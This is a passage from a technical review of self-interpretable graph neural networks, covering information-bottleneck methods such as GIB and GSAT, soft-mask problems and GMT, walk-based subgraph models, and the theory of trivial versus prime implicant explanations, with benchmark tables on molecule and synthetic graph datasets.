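where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information about the label Y, and the second charges for all information about the input graph G, at a price β. If the two labels are equally common, the first term can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the nitro group alone determines whether a molecule is mutagenic. A subgraph with just the nitro group then reaches this maximum, and adding the carbon ring increases only the charge. The ideal answer is close to the smallest subgraph that is sufficient for the label.

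Neither term can be calculated directly. The first depends on P(Y | G_S), the true probability of each label given a subgraph, which is unknown. The second depends on P(G_S), the overall probability of a subgraph, which requires summing over every graph it could have come from. The usual solution is to replace the unknown distribution with a manageable one. The resulting error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, so the direction of the error is known.

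For the first term, the classifier's own probability P_θ(Y | G_S) can stand in for the true one:

I(G_S; Y) ≥ E[log P_θ(Y | G_S)] + H(Y)

E is the average over the data, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the graph. H(Y) is constant, so maximising this lower bound is the same as minimising cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

The second term has to go down, so it needs an upper bound. Yu and colleagues considered it too hard to find a sensible reference distribution over subgraphs, and used the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

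I(G; G_S) = maximum over f of { E[f(G, G_S)] − log E[exp f(G, G′_S)] }

Here f is another network that scores pairs of graphs and subgraphs. The first average is over graphs paired with their own subgraphs, and the second is over graphs paired with subgraphs of other graphs. The better f can tell the two kinds of pairs apart, the more information a subgraph carries about the graph it came from. Any f except the best one underestimates this information, so reducing the estimate may not reduce the true value. Yu and colleagues therefore retrain f for many steps before each update of the extractor.

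This is slow. Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours for 100 passes through MolHIV, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV replication, while their own model took about 15 minutes. The results also varied widely between runs. On BA-2Motifs, GIB's explanations had an average AUROC of 86 out of 100 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 28.

Yu and colleagues score nodes instead of edges, and add a connectivity loss that encourages the model to keep or drop neighbouring nodes together. They tested their explanations by comparing the extracted fragment's chemical properties with the whole molecule's. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity against a dopamine receptor differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for fragments chosen by attention weights. Drug-likeness, on the same scale, differed by 0.38, which is slightly better than attention but too large for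 the fragment to be a good substitute for the molecule.

Their classifier also uses information from outside the fragment. It adds up the embeddings of the selected nodes, which the GNN computed on the whole graph. In the four-atom example, the carbon's vector included information from both oxygens after two rounds, so selecting only the carbon wouldn't have removed that information.

*Improving Subgraph Recognition With Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (Yu, Cao and He, 2022) replaces the troublesome estimate with a proper upper bound. Its method, VGIB, adapts the distribution of its noise to each input. The model by Miao and colleagues also depends on noise, which it applies to the edges. PGIB, a later model, combines the bottleneck with prototypes.

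### GSAT, step by step

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) first computes a score p for every edge with the formula above. For molecules, Miao and colleagues score the atoms instead and multiply the values of the two atoms in each bond. The extractor and the classifier share one GNN, except for their last layers.

GSAT then draws a random subgraph in which each edge is present with probability p, independently of the others. Training by gradient descent needs to know how a small change in p would affect the loss, but a draw that comes out as 0 or 1 usually doesn't change at all when p changes slightly. GSAT gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which takes the randomness from a separate number u, uniform between 0 and 1. With two outcomes, the weight of an edge is

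α = σ( [log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ )

For a fixed u, the weight α changes smoothly with p. Lowering the temperature τ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1. Miao and colleagues leave τ at 1. An edge with p = 0.5 then has a weight equal to u, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With p = 0.9, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.9 and a draw of u = 0.1 gives 0.5. The classifier multiplies each message by the weight of its edge, so training uses edges of random strength rather than a clean subgraph.

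The last ingredient is the penalty, which comes from an upper bound on the second term of the bottleneck:

I(G_S; G) ≤ E[KL(P(G_S | G) ‖ Q(G_S))]

This holds for any reference distribution Q. Miao and colleagues choose one in which every edge is present with the same fixed probability r, whatever the graph looks like. The KL divergence is then, apart from a constant, a sum over the edges of

p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − r))

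An edge costs nothing if its score equals r, because its presence then reveals nothing about the graph. It costs more as the outcome becomes more certain in either direction:

| Score p | Penalty with r = 0.5 | Penalty with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The training loss is the cross-entropy plus β times this sum. Since β is set to one divided by the number of edges, the second term is the average penalty per edge.

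The nine-bond molecule with one nitro group illustrates the trade-off. We assume that r = 0.5, that each draw either keeps a bond or drops it entirely, and that the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 if both nitrogen–oxygen bonds are present and 0.05 otherwise. If all nine scores are 0.5, both bonds are present 25 per cent of the time, and the average cross-entropy is 2.26. Raising the scores of those two bonds to 0.9 means both are present 81 per cent of the time. The average cross-entropy then falls to 0.61, while the average penalty rises only from 0 to 0.08. Raising the score of a ring bond to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the penalty without lowering the cross-entropy, so the ring bonds' scores stay at 0.5.

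The scores are therefore easy to misread. With r = 0.7, the value Miao and colleagues use for most datasets, an irrelevant edge gets a score near 0.7, so a score is evidence of relevance only to the extent that it exceeds 0.7. For their drawings, they rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This makes the pictures clearer, but it would also make some edges stand out strongly in a graph whose scores were all nearly equal, as they might well be for a non-mutagenic molecule with no deciding motif.

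Because GSAT does not limit the subgraph's size or require it to be connected, it can mark several separate pieces. Miao and colleagues trained it to distinguish graphs with two houses from graphs with three, and they show examples in which it marked all the houses.

They also prove that the bottleneck objective favours the true cause of the label over features that merely correlate with it in the training data. The proof assumes that one subgraph pattern determines the label through an invertible function, apart from independent noise. Invertibility is a strong condition because it requires each label to correspond to a single pattern. Mutagenic molecules violate it if some have a nitro group and others an amino group. The theorem also applies to the exact objective, while training uses bounds on it.

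### Restricting the number of edges instead

GISST, by Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, uses a sparsity penalty. It multiplies each edge by its score, gives the weighted graph to the classifier, and adds two charges to the loss. One is proportional to the sum of the scores, which pushes them all towards 0. The other is proportional to their entropy,

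−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest, at 0.69, when p = 0.5. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, which would push scores towards 0.5, the opposite of the effect it describes.) An irrelevant edge thus ends up near 0 in GISST and near r in GSAT. GISST's scores are easier to read, but the model pays for every edge it keeps, even when the evidence really is large.

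GISST also scores the node features, with one score per feature for the whole dataset. It computes an edge's score from the features of its two nodes, without message passing, so a nitrogen–oxygen bond gets the same score in a nitro group as anywhere else. In BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have identical features, every edge would get the same score. To explain a single prediction, Lin and colleagues use the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, so the scores are closer to a filter for the whole dataset. They measured explanation precision only on tasks that label single nodes, and compared drawings by eye for tasks that label whole graphs.

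*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the edges, for example the 40 per cent with the highest scores. A BA-2Motifs graph has about 25 edges, so DIR would keep ten. The motif is either a house, which has six edges, or a five-node cycle, which has five, so at least four of the ten would lie outside the motif. The explanation also grows with the graph, even if the motif stays the same size.

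To learn which edges belong in that share, DIR stores the discarded parts of all graphs and pairs each kept part with discarded parts from other graphs. During training, a second classifier that sees only the discarded part adjusts the prediction. DIR minimises both the average and the variance of the loss across these pairings, because the choice of discarded part shouldn't matter if the kept part determines the label. After training, DIR drops the second classifier and predicts from the kept part alone. A separate GNN encodes that part, so DIR comes closer than GIB to a classifier that sees only the explanation.

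Loose limits on the explanation's size also make it less reliable. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) reports that the same model gives different explanations when trained with different random seeds, and attributes this to redundant material that loose limits leave in the explanation. The redundancy is hard to remove, but combining several trained models reduces the harm.

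### Does the randomness help?

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset that later papers also use. Each graph joins a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a motif (a cycle, house or "crane"), and only the motif determines the label. In the training data, however, each motif is attached to one particular base with probability b. If b is 0.9, a classifier that uses only the base is right 90 per cent of the time. In the test data the pairing is random, so the same classifier would score about 33 per cent.

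Miao and colleagues ran GSAT on this data with two types of GNN, GIN and PNA. GIN adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and PNA combines sums of these vectors with their averages, extremes and standard deviations. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN alone | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| GIN with GSAT | 53 | 49 | 44 |
| PNA alone | 68 | 66 | 61 |
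| PNA with GSAT | 69 | 64 | 57 |

GSAT clearly helped GIN. With PNA, it made little difference at b = 0.5 and seems to have done harm at b = 0.9, where protection against spurious correlations should matter most. When Miao and colleagues used the same GNN as the DIR paper, GSAT scored 53, 57 and 53 per cent, while DIR scored 46, 43 and 40 per cent. These scores are all low for a task in which the motif always determines the label.

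They then removed parts of GSAT to see what each contributes to the explanations. With GIN and b = 0.5, the full model's explanations had an AUROC of 80. This fell to 66 without the penalty, and to 60 with the penalty but no random draws. A model with neither scored 63. The order was the same for b = 0.7 and b = 0.9. It makes sense that the penalty alone doesn't help, since a classifier can easily adapt to edges that all have a constant weight of 0.7. The penalty blocks information only when the weights are random. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 points, and the differences between versions were much smaller with PNA.

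Miao and colleagues also replaced their penalty with a penalty on the sum of the scores, similar to one of GISST's. Their own penalty gave consistently better explanations on Spurious-Motif, even after they tuned the alternative. On the molecules that Luo and colleagues marked, GSAT's AUROC was 99.6, compared with 91 for GIB and 61 for PGExplainer. The 61 overstates the gap, because Luo and colleagues reported 87 for PGExplainer using a selected pre-trained classifier, whereas Miao and colleagues trained a new classifier for each run.

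### A soft mask is not an average

GISST gives its classifier a soft mask, a single graph whose edges have fractional weights. GSAT's random weights are also mostly fractions. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, object that this isn't what the theory calls for. If p is the probability that an edge belongs to the explanation, the model's prediction should be the average of its predictions over all the subgraphs that could result:

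F(p) = Σ f(G_S) × Π p_e (edges in G_S) × Π (1 − p_e) (edges left out), summed over all subgraphs G_S

This is the multilinear extension of f, a standard way to extend a function of sets to fractional membership. Computing it exactly for a graph with m edges takes 2^m runs of the classifier, whereas a soft mask takes one because it averages the subgraphs before classifying them. The two results are guaranteed to be equal only if the classifier is linear.

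A soft mask can give a different output from the average over subgraphs. Suppose part of a network computes ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − 1), where m₁ and m₂ are 1 if an edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is 1 if both edges are present and 0 otherwise, much like a detector for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group. If each edge is present independently with probability 0.5, both are present in a quarter of the subgraphs, so the average output is 0.25. The soft mask sets both values to 0.5, so the output is ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, the same as if the group were absent.

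The soft mask can also make the output higher than the average. A unit that computes min(m₁ + m₂, 1) to detect whether at least one edge is present averages 0.75, but outputs 1 with the soft mask. The gap shrinks as the scores approach 0 or 1. With scores of 0.9, the first detector averages 0.81 and outputs 0.8 with the soft mask.

Chen and colleagues prove that the problem arises even in a GNN without nonlinear functions, if it has more than one round of message passing. A message can cross an edge and return in the next round, which multiplies it by the edge's weight twice. In a real subgraph, the weight is either 0 or 1, and squaring it changes nothing, so an edge with a score of 0.5 still multiplies the message by 0.5 on average. The soft mask uses 0.5 itself as the weight, so the message returns multiplied by 0.25.

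A classifier trained on soft masks can learn to use them, and its predictions may be excellent, but the scores become less meaningful. A score of 0.5 no longer means that the classifier uses the edge in half the cases, and the pattern of fractional scores can carry information that no actual subgraph contains.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues replace the learned scores with random ones of similar average and spread, and record how much the predictions change, which they call counterfactual fidelity. On BA-2Motifs and the mutagenicity data, GSAT's fidelity was two to three times lower than that of a model that averages over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. Low fidelity is a bad sign, because scores that hardly affect the predictions can't explain them. A high value still doesn't prove that the scores mark the right edges, since a model could react strongly to scores that mark the wrong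 ones.

### GMT

The proposed remedy, the Graph Multilinear Network (GMT), comes in two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing, so no weight is multiplied by itself. GMT-sam draws several real subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. It uses Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimator, which rounds each weight to 0 or 1 in the forward pass but ignores the rounding when computing gradients.

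GMT-sam gets closer to the true average as it takes more samples, but the theorem bounds its error only loosely at realistic numbers of samples. With two classes and 100 samples, the error is at most 0.2 with a probability of at least 63 per cent. In practice the error should usually be much smaller.

Averaging over repeated samples is too slow for everyday use, so Chen and colleagues add a final stage. They freeze the trained extractor and train a new classifier on its output, without repeated sampling. The final model therefore no longer computes the average that motivated the design, but the sampling is still used earlier to train a better extractor.

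This last stage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Spurious-Motif, using GIN:

| Model | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47 | 44 | 45 |
| GSAT, new classifier | 47 | 45 | 48 |
| GMT-sam | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| GMT-sam, new classifier | 60 | 54 | 56 |

Before retraining, GMT-sam is hardly better than GSAT. But training a new classifier on the extracted subgraphs improves GMT-sam by 6 to 13 points and GSAT by almost nothing, which suggests that GMT-sam's extractor selects more useful edges.

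The explanation scores also improved. With GIN, the AUROC rose from 74 to 86 at b = 0.5, from 73 to 85 at b = 0.7 and from 65 to 73 at b = 0.9. At b = 0.9, the simpler GMT-lin scored higher still, at 81. On BA-2Motifs and the mutagenicity data, GSAT already scored about 99, which left little room for improvement. GMT-lin also gave better explanations than GMT-sam on most of the datasets whose nodes have positions in space, such as particle tracks.

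These comparisons use GSAT trained from scratch. Miao and colleagues also trained a version that starts from an already trained GNN. On the same three datasets, that version's reported AUROCs were 86, 86 and 84, which equal or exceed GMT-sam's, but its accuracy was much lower, at 47, 41 and 40 per cent. Results from separate papers aren't strictly comparable, and Chen and colleagues got lower figures for ordinary GSAT than Miao and colleagues did in most of these tests. Still, starting from a trained GNN may improve GSAT's explanations as much as sampling does, so the evidence for GMT is stronger on accuracy than on explanations.

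### Finding subgraphs by walking

Another way to avoid fractional weights is to build the subgraph piece by piece. In *Combining Stochastic Explainers and Subgraph Neural Networks can Increase Expressivity and Interpretability*, Spinelli, Guerra and colleagues (2023) took a step towards this. They trained a GNN, used a modified PGExplainer to produce several all-or-nothing subgraphs of each graph, and then trained a larger classifier on them. Classifiers trained on collections of subgraphs can distinguish some graphs that ordinary message passing can't, but the subgraphs usually come from deleting nodes or edges systematically or at random. The learned subgraphs gave about the same accuracy as these usual methods, for example 76.3 per cent on PROTEINS compared with 74.0 to 76.6, and could also serve as an explanation.

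*Self-Interpretable Subgraph Neural Network with Deep Reinforcement Walk Exploration* (Huang and Kasai, 2026) replaces the explainer with an agent that learns to walk through the graph. The agent chooses a starting node and then moves to a neighbour at each step, up to a maximum length. Its reward for a step is the resulting drop in the classification loss. A deep Q-network, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates the total future reward of each possible move, and after training the agent always takes the move with the highest estimate. The agent starts from several of the most promising nodes, producing several walks per graph. A separate output model joins the embeddings of the visited nodes in order and predicts the label from them. Training alternates between the agent and the output model.

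Walking keeps the number of options small. A method that grows a subgraph has to consider every neighbour of every node it has already collected, while one that walks considers only the neighbours of its current node. With 16 steps and two candidates per node, walking gives 32 options in total and growing gives 272. A walk can still cover any connected subgraph because it can revisit nodes, though each revisit uses up a step. Covering a nitro group and the carbon next to it takes five visits for four atoms: oxygen, nitrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon. On MUTAG, walking took 45 milliseconds and growing subgraphs took 124.

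Huang and Kasai compared their method's accuracy, in per cent, with published results for other methods. PTC-MR, BZR, COX2 and NCI109 are also molecule datasets, and IMDB-BINARY contains networks linking actors who appeared in the same films.

| Dataset | Learned walks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| PTC-MR | 75.6 | 71.0 |
| BZR | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| COX2 | 88.7 | 86.7 |
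| PROTEINS | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| NCI109 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

These figures overestimate accuracy on new graphs. Huang and Kasai split each dataset into ten parts, test on one part at a time and report the highest accuracy reached on it during training, so they are also using the test data to choose when to stop. They note that many related papers do the same, which makes the comparison fairer, but the figures are still too high. The margins are also small. The 2.9-point lead on MUTAG is about five molecules out of 188.

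The walking version beat a version that grows subgraphs on six of the seven datasets, including by 12 points on NCI109. But the walking version also represents a subgraph by keeping the visited nodes in order, while the other averages them, so these results don't show that walking finds better subgraphs.

Huang and Kasai report an explanation AUROC of 0.92 on BA-2Motifs and 0.90 on Mutagenicity, compared with 0.85 and 0.88 for GFlowExplainer, the best of five post-hoc explainers. They took the competing figures from the GFlowExplainer paper, where PGExplainer scores only 0.13 on BA-2Motifs. On that dataset, Miao and colleagues measured 0.85 for PGExplainer and 0.99 for GSAT, which Huang and Kasai left out of their comparison.

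The output model, like GIB's, takes its node embeddings from a GNN that has processed the whole graph. The walk determines which embeddings count towards the prediction, but each embedding already contains information from neighbours that the walk may not have visited. Huang and Kasai keep this GNN shallow, which limits how far the information can spread.

Their case studies follow single graphs through training. On BA-2Motifs, the walks came to cover the house or the cycle as accuracy rose from 53 to 100 per cent. On MUTAG, where walks had up to 16 steps and molecules average 18 atoms, they report that the model finds the nitro group in mutagenic molecules and avoids it in non-mutagenic molecules that have one. They count this as a success, but every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so an agent that visits the group only when the molecule is mutagenic must have recognised the class from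 something else. The output model can then predict the label from where the agent went.

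## What does the smallest sufficient subgraph reveal about the classifier?

Most of the models above are trained with a penalty for every edge they mark, which pushes them towards the smallest subgraph that still gets the right label. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues work out what this subgraph could tell a reader about the classifier if training succeeded completely. It could tell the reader a good deal when the label depends on a motif, but for other labels, very different classifiers can produce identical explanations.

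### Trivial and prime implicant explanations

Suppose a classifier gives a graph G some label. A subgraph R of G is a trivial explanation if the classifier gives R the same label and no smaller subgraph of G gets that label. (Azzolin and colleagues renamed these "minimal explanations" in the published version.)

A prime implicant explanation R must meet a stricter condition. The classifier must give the same label to R and to every subgraph of G that contains R, and no proper part of R may have this property. The idea comes from logic, where the complete set of prime implicants is enough to reconstruct a propositional formula. Abductive explanations are closely related but apply to inputs with a fixed list of features. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines one as a set of feature values, none of them superfluous, that determines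 the prediction whatever values the other features take.

In the nine-bond molecule, if a classifier says "mutagenic" whenever it finds a nitro group, both definitions pick out the nitro group.

### When training favours trivial explanations

The main theorem concerns GISST, GSAT and models with similar losses, such as GMT. It assumes that the whole model always predicts correctly and that its classifier would give the true label to any graph, including a fragment. It also assumes that the extractor gives every marked edge a score of 1 and every unmarked edge a score of 0 in GISST or r in GSAT.

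Under these assumptions, the classification loss is already as low as possible, so only the penalty can fall. For a given graph, the penalties of GISST and GSAT then depend only on the number of marked edges, so both are lowest for the smallest subgraph with the right label, which is a trivial explanation. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the edges even when fewer would be enough.

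The proof fits GISST better than GSAT. It assumes that GSAT's classifier receives only the marked edges, but in training an edge with score r is still present with probability r. If each draw keeps or drops an edge entirely, a classifier can be right on every draw only if the marked edges determine the label regardless of which other edges are present. This is much closer to the condition for a prime implicant, so GSAT's ideal explanations may be better than the theorem suggests.

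The assumption about fragments is also strong. A classifier trained together with an extractor can learn its own way of processing fragments, and *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that many models can then reach the lowest possible loss while producing explanations unrelated to how they make predictions.

Trained models can also fail to find the smallest sufficient subgraph. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the GISST-style size penalty that SMGNN adds to GSAT's extractor. On BA-2Motifs, accuracy was about 95 to 97 per cent with weaker penalties, but fell to 93 and then 81 per cent with the two strongest. They also fed several models their own explanations as new inputs, and the edge scores changed, mostly outside the motif. A trivial explanation would stay the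 same under this test, because it contains no smaller subgraph with the same label, so the trained models were evidently marking more of the graph than they needed.

### Two classifiers with the same explanations

The central example uses two classifiers. One outputs "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and the other outputs "yes" if every node has an edge. For a graph with two joined nodes and a third node on its own, the first outputs "yes" and the second outputs "no".

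Whenever both say "yes", their trivial explanations are the same. A single edge with its two end nodes satisfies the first rule, and it also satisfies the second, since both of its nodes have an edge. Nothing smaller satisfies either. Prime implicants do separate the two rules:

| Graph | Trivial explanation for either rule | Prime implicant for "some edge exists" | Prime implicant for "every node has an edge" |
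|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | any one edge | any one edge | any two edges |
| Nitro group and its carbon | any one bond | any one bond | all three bonds |
| Nine-bond molecule | any one bond | any one bond | a set of five or six bonds |

In the triangle, one edge isn't a prime implicant for the second rule because adding back the third node without its edges would change the label to "no". Two edges reach all three nodes, so adding back the third edge can't leave a node isolated.

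Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the trivial explanations for all the graphs that both classifiers label "yes" are the same under either rule. This matters for methods that build an explanation of a whole class from explanations of single predictions. Conversely, Azzolin and colleagues prove that over all graphs with a given label, the prime implicants include every trivial explanation, so two classifiers that share all their prime implicants also share their trivial explanations.

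Explanations of "No" labels can be even stranger. In the graph with two joined nodes and one isolated node, any of the three nodes can serve as the explanation for the second classifier's label, because a joined node taken without its edge is also isolated. A user would expect only the isolated node to qualify.

The example depends on removing nodes along with edges. A model that only sets edge weights to zero may leave every node in the readout, so the isolated ones could still affect the classifier's output.

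### Why motifs are the favourable case

A motif rule has the form "there exist nodes x₁, …, x_k such that …", followed by a list of required edges and node features. When the label is "yes", the smallest subgraph with that label contains such nodes, and adding more of the graph can't remove them, so the label stays the same. Removing any part of the subgraph changes the label, because nothing smaller has it. Every trivial explanation of a "yes" is therefore also a prime implicant.

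The rule must not require something to be missing, so in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) state their version for formulas without negation. For example, the rule "two atoms exist that are not bonded to each other" requires a missing bond. If an explanation may drop bonds as well as atoms, it can show two bonded atoms without their bond. Those two atoms then satisfy the rule, but they stop satisfying it when the bond is restored.

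Even for a motif, a trivial explanation can score zero on necessity, as one of two nitro groups did. For the rule "some edge exists", the whole graph is the explanation with the best faithfulness score. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also describes the training objectives of self-interpretable GNNs as misaligned with faithfulness.

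### Prime implicants are expensive and sometimes empty

Azzolin and colleagues advise against training models to produce prime implicants instead, because such explanations can be very large. Even for a rule as simple as "every node has an edge", a prime implicant is an edge cover, a set of edges that touches every node. An edge cover needs at least half as many edges as the graph has nodes, so the explanation for a graph with 1,000 nodes contains at least 500 edges.

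These subgraphs are also hard to find, or even to check. For an arbitrary classifier, checking one means testing the label on every subgraph that contains it. An average molecule in Mutagenicity has about 31 bonds, so checking a two-bond explanation could mean running the classifier on those two bonds plus every combination of the other 29, which is about 540 million runs. Checking can be much easier when the classifier has a simple, known structure, but trained GNNs seldom do.

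The work by Weinbauer and colleagues points to a further problem with the definition above, which compares an explanation only with other parts of the same graph. Some labels survive any deletion, so every part of the graph passes the test. Removing parts of a graph without cycles never creates a cycle, so any single node is enough to explain the label "has no cycles". The same is true of "non-mutagenic", if it means only that a molecule contains no harmful group. A single carbon atom is then both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant for every non-mutagenic molecule that contains carbon. Prime implicants are generally more informative than trivial explanations, but they don't solve this problem for a class that has no motif.

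A stricter definition would require every other graph that contains the explanation to get the same label too. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that all predictions have such explanations exactly when no graph in the task is contained in a graph with a different label. The label "connected" has no such explanation, not even the whole graph, because adding an isolated node to any connected graph makes it disconnected.

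### Adding a second channel

Azzolin and colleagues propose leaving motifs to the subgraph model and handling the rest separately. Their dual-channel GNN has a topological channel, which is an ordinary self-explainable model such as GSAT, and a rule channel, which in their experiments is a linear classifier:

output = σ(W × the sum of all node features)

If the features record node types, the sum is a count of each type, and W contains the weight on each count. For example, equal and opposite weights on red and blue nodes give the rule "at least as many red nodes as blue".

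A small network then combines the two outputs and shows how much it relies on each. The network could use the exact confidence of the rule channel as extra information, and the rule a reader extracts would then differ from the one in use. To prevent this, training gradually sharpens both outputs towards 0 or 1. On a task that requires at least two red nodes, the learned threshold averaged 0.17 without sharpening and varied widely between runs. With sharpening it averaged 1.23, which means at least two red nodes because node counts are whole numbers.

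They tested the design on three synthetic datasets. In RedBlueNodes, the label indicates whether a random graph has at least as many red nodes as blue. In TopoFeature, a positive graph must contain a cycle and at least two red nodes. GOODMotif, like Spurious-Motif, joins a base to the motif that determines the label. The table gives percentage accuracy on familiar test graphs, then on two kinds of unfamiliar ones.

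| Dataset | Test graphs | GSAT | GSAT with rule channel | SMGNN | SMGNN with rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | familiar | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| RedBlueNodes | larger | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| RedBlueNodes | different random model | 98 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| TopoFeature | familiar | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| TopoFeature | larger | 81 | 87 | 55 | 93 |
| TopoFeature | different random model | 87 | 86 | 75 | 98 |
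| GOODMotif | familiar | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| GOODMotif | new bases, first set | 67 | 72 | 65 | 82 |
| GOODMotif | new bases, second set | 57 | 49 | 62 | 43 |

RedBlueNodes best shows why a subgraph is the wrong form for some rules. In a graph with 30 red and 25 blue nodes, one red node is a trivial explanation and any 25 red nodes are a prime implicant. Someone who didn't already know the rule wouldn't infer from either that it depends on comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes. GSAT gave most edges a score near 0.3, its value of r on this task, so it highlighted almost nothing. The dual-channel models relied on the rule channel, and their accuracy fell to 50 per cent without it.

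On TopoFeature they used both channels, and removing either one cut accuracy to between 50 and 60 per cent. On its own, SMGNN had marked the cycle but not the red nodes. Once the rule channel was counting red nodes, SMGNN's edge scores concentrated on the cycle, and its explanations became much more faithful. Azzolin and colleagues divide the faithfulness of randomly shuffled scores by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the real explanation is no better than a random one. This ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.04 for SMGNN. For GSAT it barely moved, from 0.42 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

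GOODMotif should have been easy for subgraph explanations, since only the motif matters. The dual-channel models correctly ignored the rule channel there, yet SMGNN's ratio was 1.00 with or without it. According to the theory, a trivial explanation would be a good target on this task, but the trained model evidently didn't reach it. The changes on new bases go in both directions, with standard deviations of up to 13 points, and are hard to attribute to a channel the models weren't using.

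### Results on real data

The gains on real data were small. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, except for AIDS (F1) and BBBP (AUROC). Each arrow goes from the plain model's score to the score of its dual-channel version. AIDS contains molecules labelled by activity against HIV, Graph-SST2 contains sentences labelled by sentiment, and MNIST75sp contains handwritten digits divided into patches.

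| Dataset | GIN | GISST | GSAT | SMGNN | Channel in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 96 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 99 | mostly rule |
| Graph-SST2 | 88 | 85 → 87 | 86 → 87 | 86 → 87 | mostly rule |
| MUTAG | 81 | 78 → 79 | 79 → 79 | 79 → 80 | topological |
| BBBP | 68 | 66 → 65 | 66 → 65 | 66 → 65 | topological |
| MNIST75sp | 92 | 91 → 91 | 94 → 94 | 92 → 93 | topological |

No model gained more than two points, and the standard deviations are mostly between one and three. On BBBP, all three lost a point. An ordinary GIN without any explanation did better than every version on MUTAG, BBBP and Graph-SST2. So the second channel seems to do little harm to accuracy, but these figures are no reason to expect it to improve accuracy.

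Molecule size alone is nearly enough to solve the AIDS dataset, which is supposed to test whether a model can recognise activity against HIV. Azzolin and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature equal to 1, so that the sum of the features includes the number of atoms, and they penalised complicated rules heavily. In the runs that selected the rule channel, which were at least eight of ten for each model, the F1 score was 99 and the rule was close to "at most 13 atoms". The plain models scored 68 to 70 under the same penalties. An earlier GSAT run had reached a perfect score on the original data, but its marked subgraphs gave no clear sign of which rule it was using.

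A linear rule can't express much more than weighted counts. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* addresses a similar problem, that marking a subgraph does not show how it contributes to the prediction, by looking for explicit logical rules.

### Which tasks are motif tasks?

Looking for structural alerts for toxicity is the clearest practical example of a motif task, since a chemist looks for particular groups of atoms whose presence is a warning. Azzolin and colleagues also cite the search for a structural class of antibiotics. Comparing two totals, or checking that a network is connected or that every node meets some condition, is not a motif task. Sentiment classification usually isn't one either. Weinbauer and colleagues give the example of "great", which is positive on its own but not inside "not great".

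A size rule such as "more than 13 atoms" technically has the form of a motif rule, because it means that 14 different atoms exist. The theorem therefore applies, and any 14 atoms are a correct explanation, but few readers would guess the rule from a drawing of them.

For existing datasets there is a partial test. If a label depended only on the presence of a motif, a graph with the label could never lie inside a graph without it. Weinbauer and colleagues searched for graphs that lie inside a differently labelled one, after removing duplicates:

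| Dataset | Graphs | Inside a differently labelled graph |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 183 | 25 (14%) |
| PROTEINS | 1,066 | 84 (7.9%) |
| NCI1 | 4,032 | 171 (4.2%) |
| AIDS | 1,933 | 81 (4.2%) |
| ENZYMES | 595 | 13 (2.2%) |
| Mutagenicity | 4,333 | 13 (0.3%) |

Some of these pairs are consistent with a motif rule. A mutagenic molecule can contain a non-mutagenic one because the larger molecule may have a harmful group that the smaller one lacks. But MUTAG has conflicts in both directions, including a mutagenic molecule that lies entirely inside a non-mutagenic one, which no motif, known or unknown, can explain. Mutagenicity also has conflicts in both directions, but they involve only 13 molecules, so it is much closer to a motif task. In AIDS, all the conflicts run in the same direction, which fits a motif rule and the size rule equally well.

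## Can an accurate model give an explanation unrelated to how it decides?

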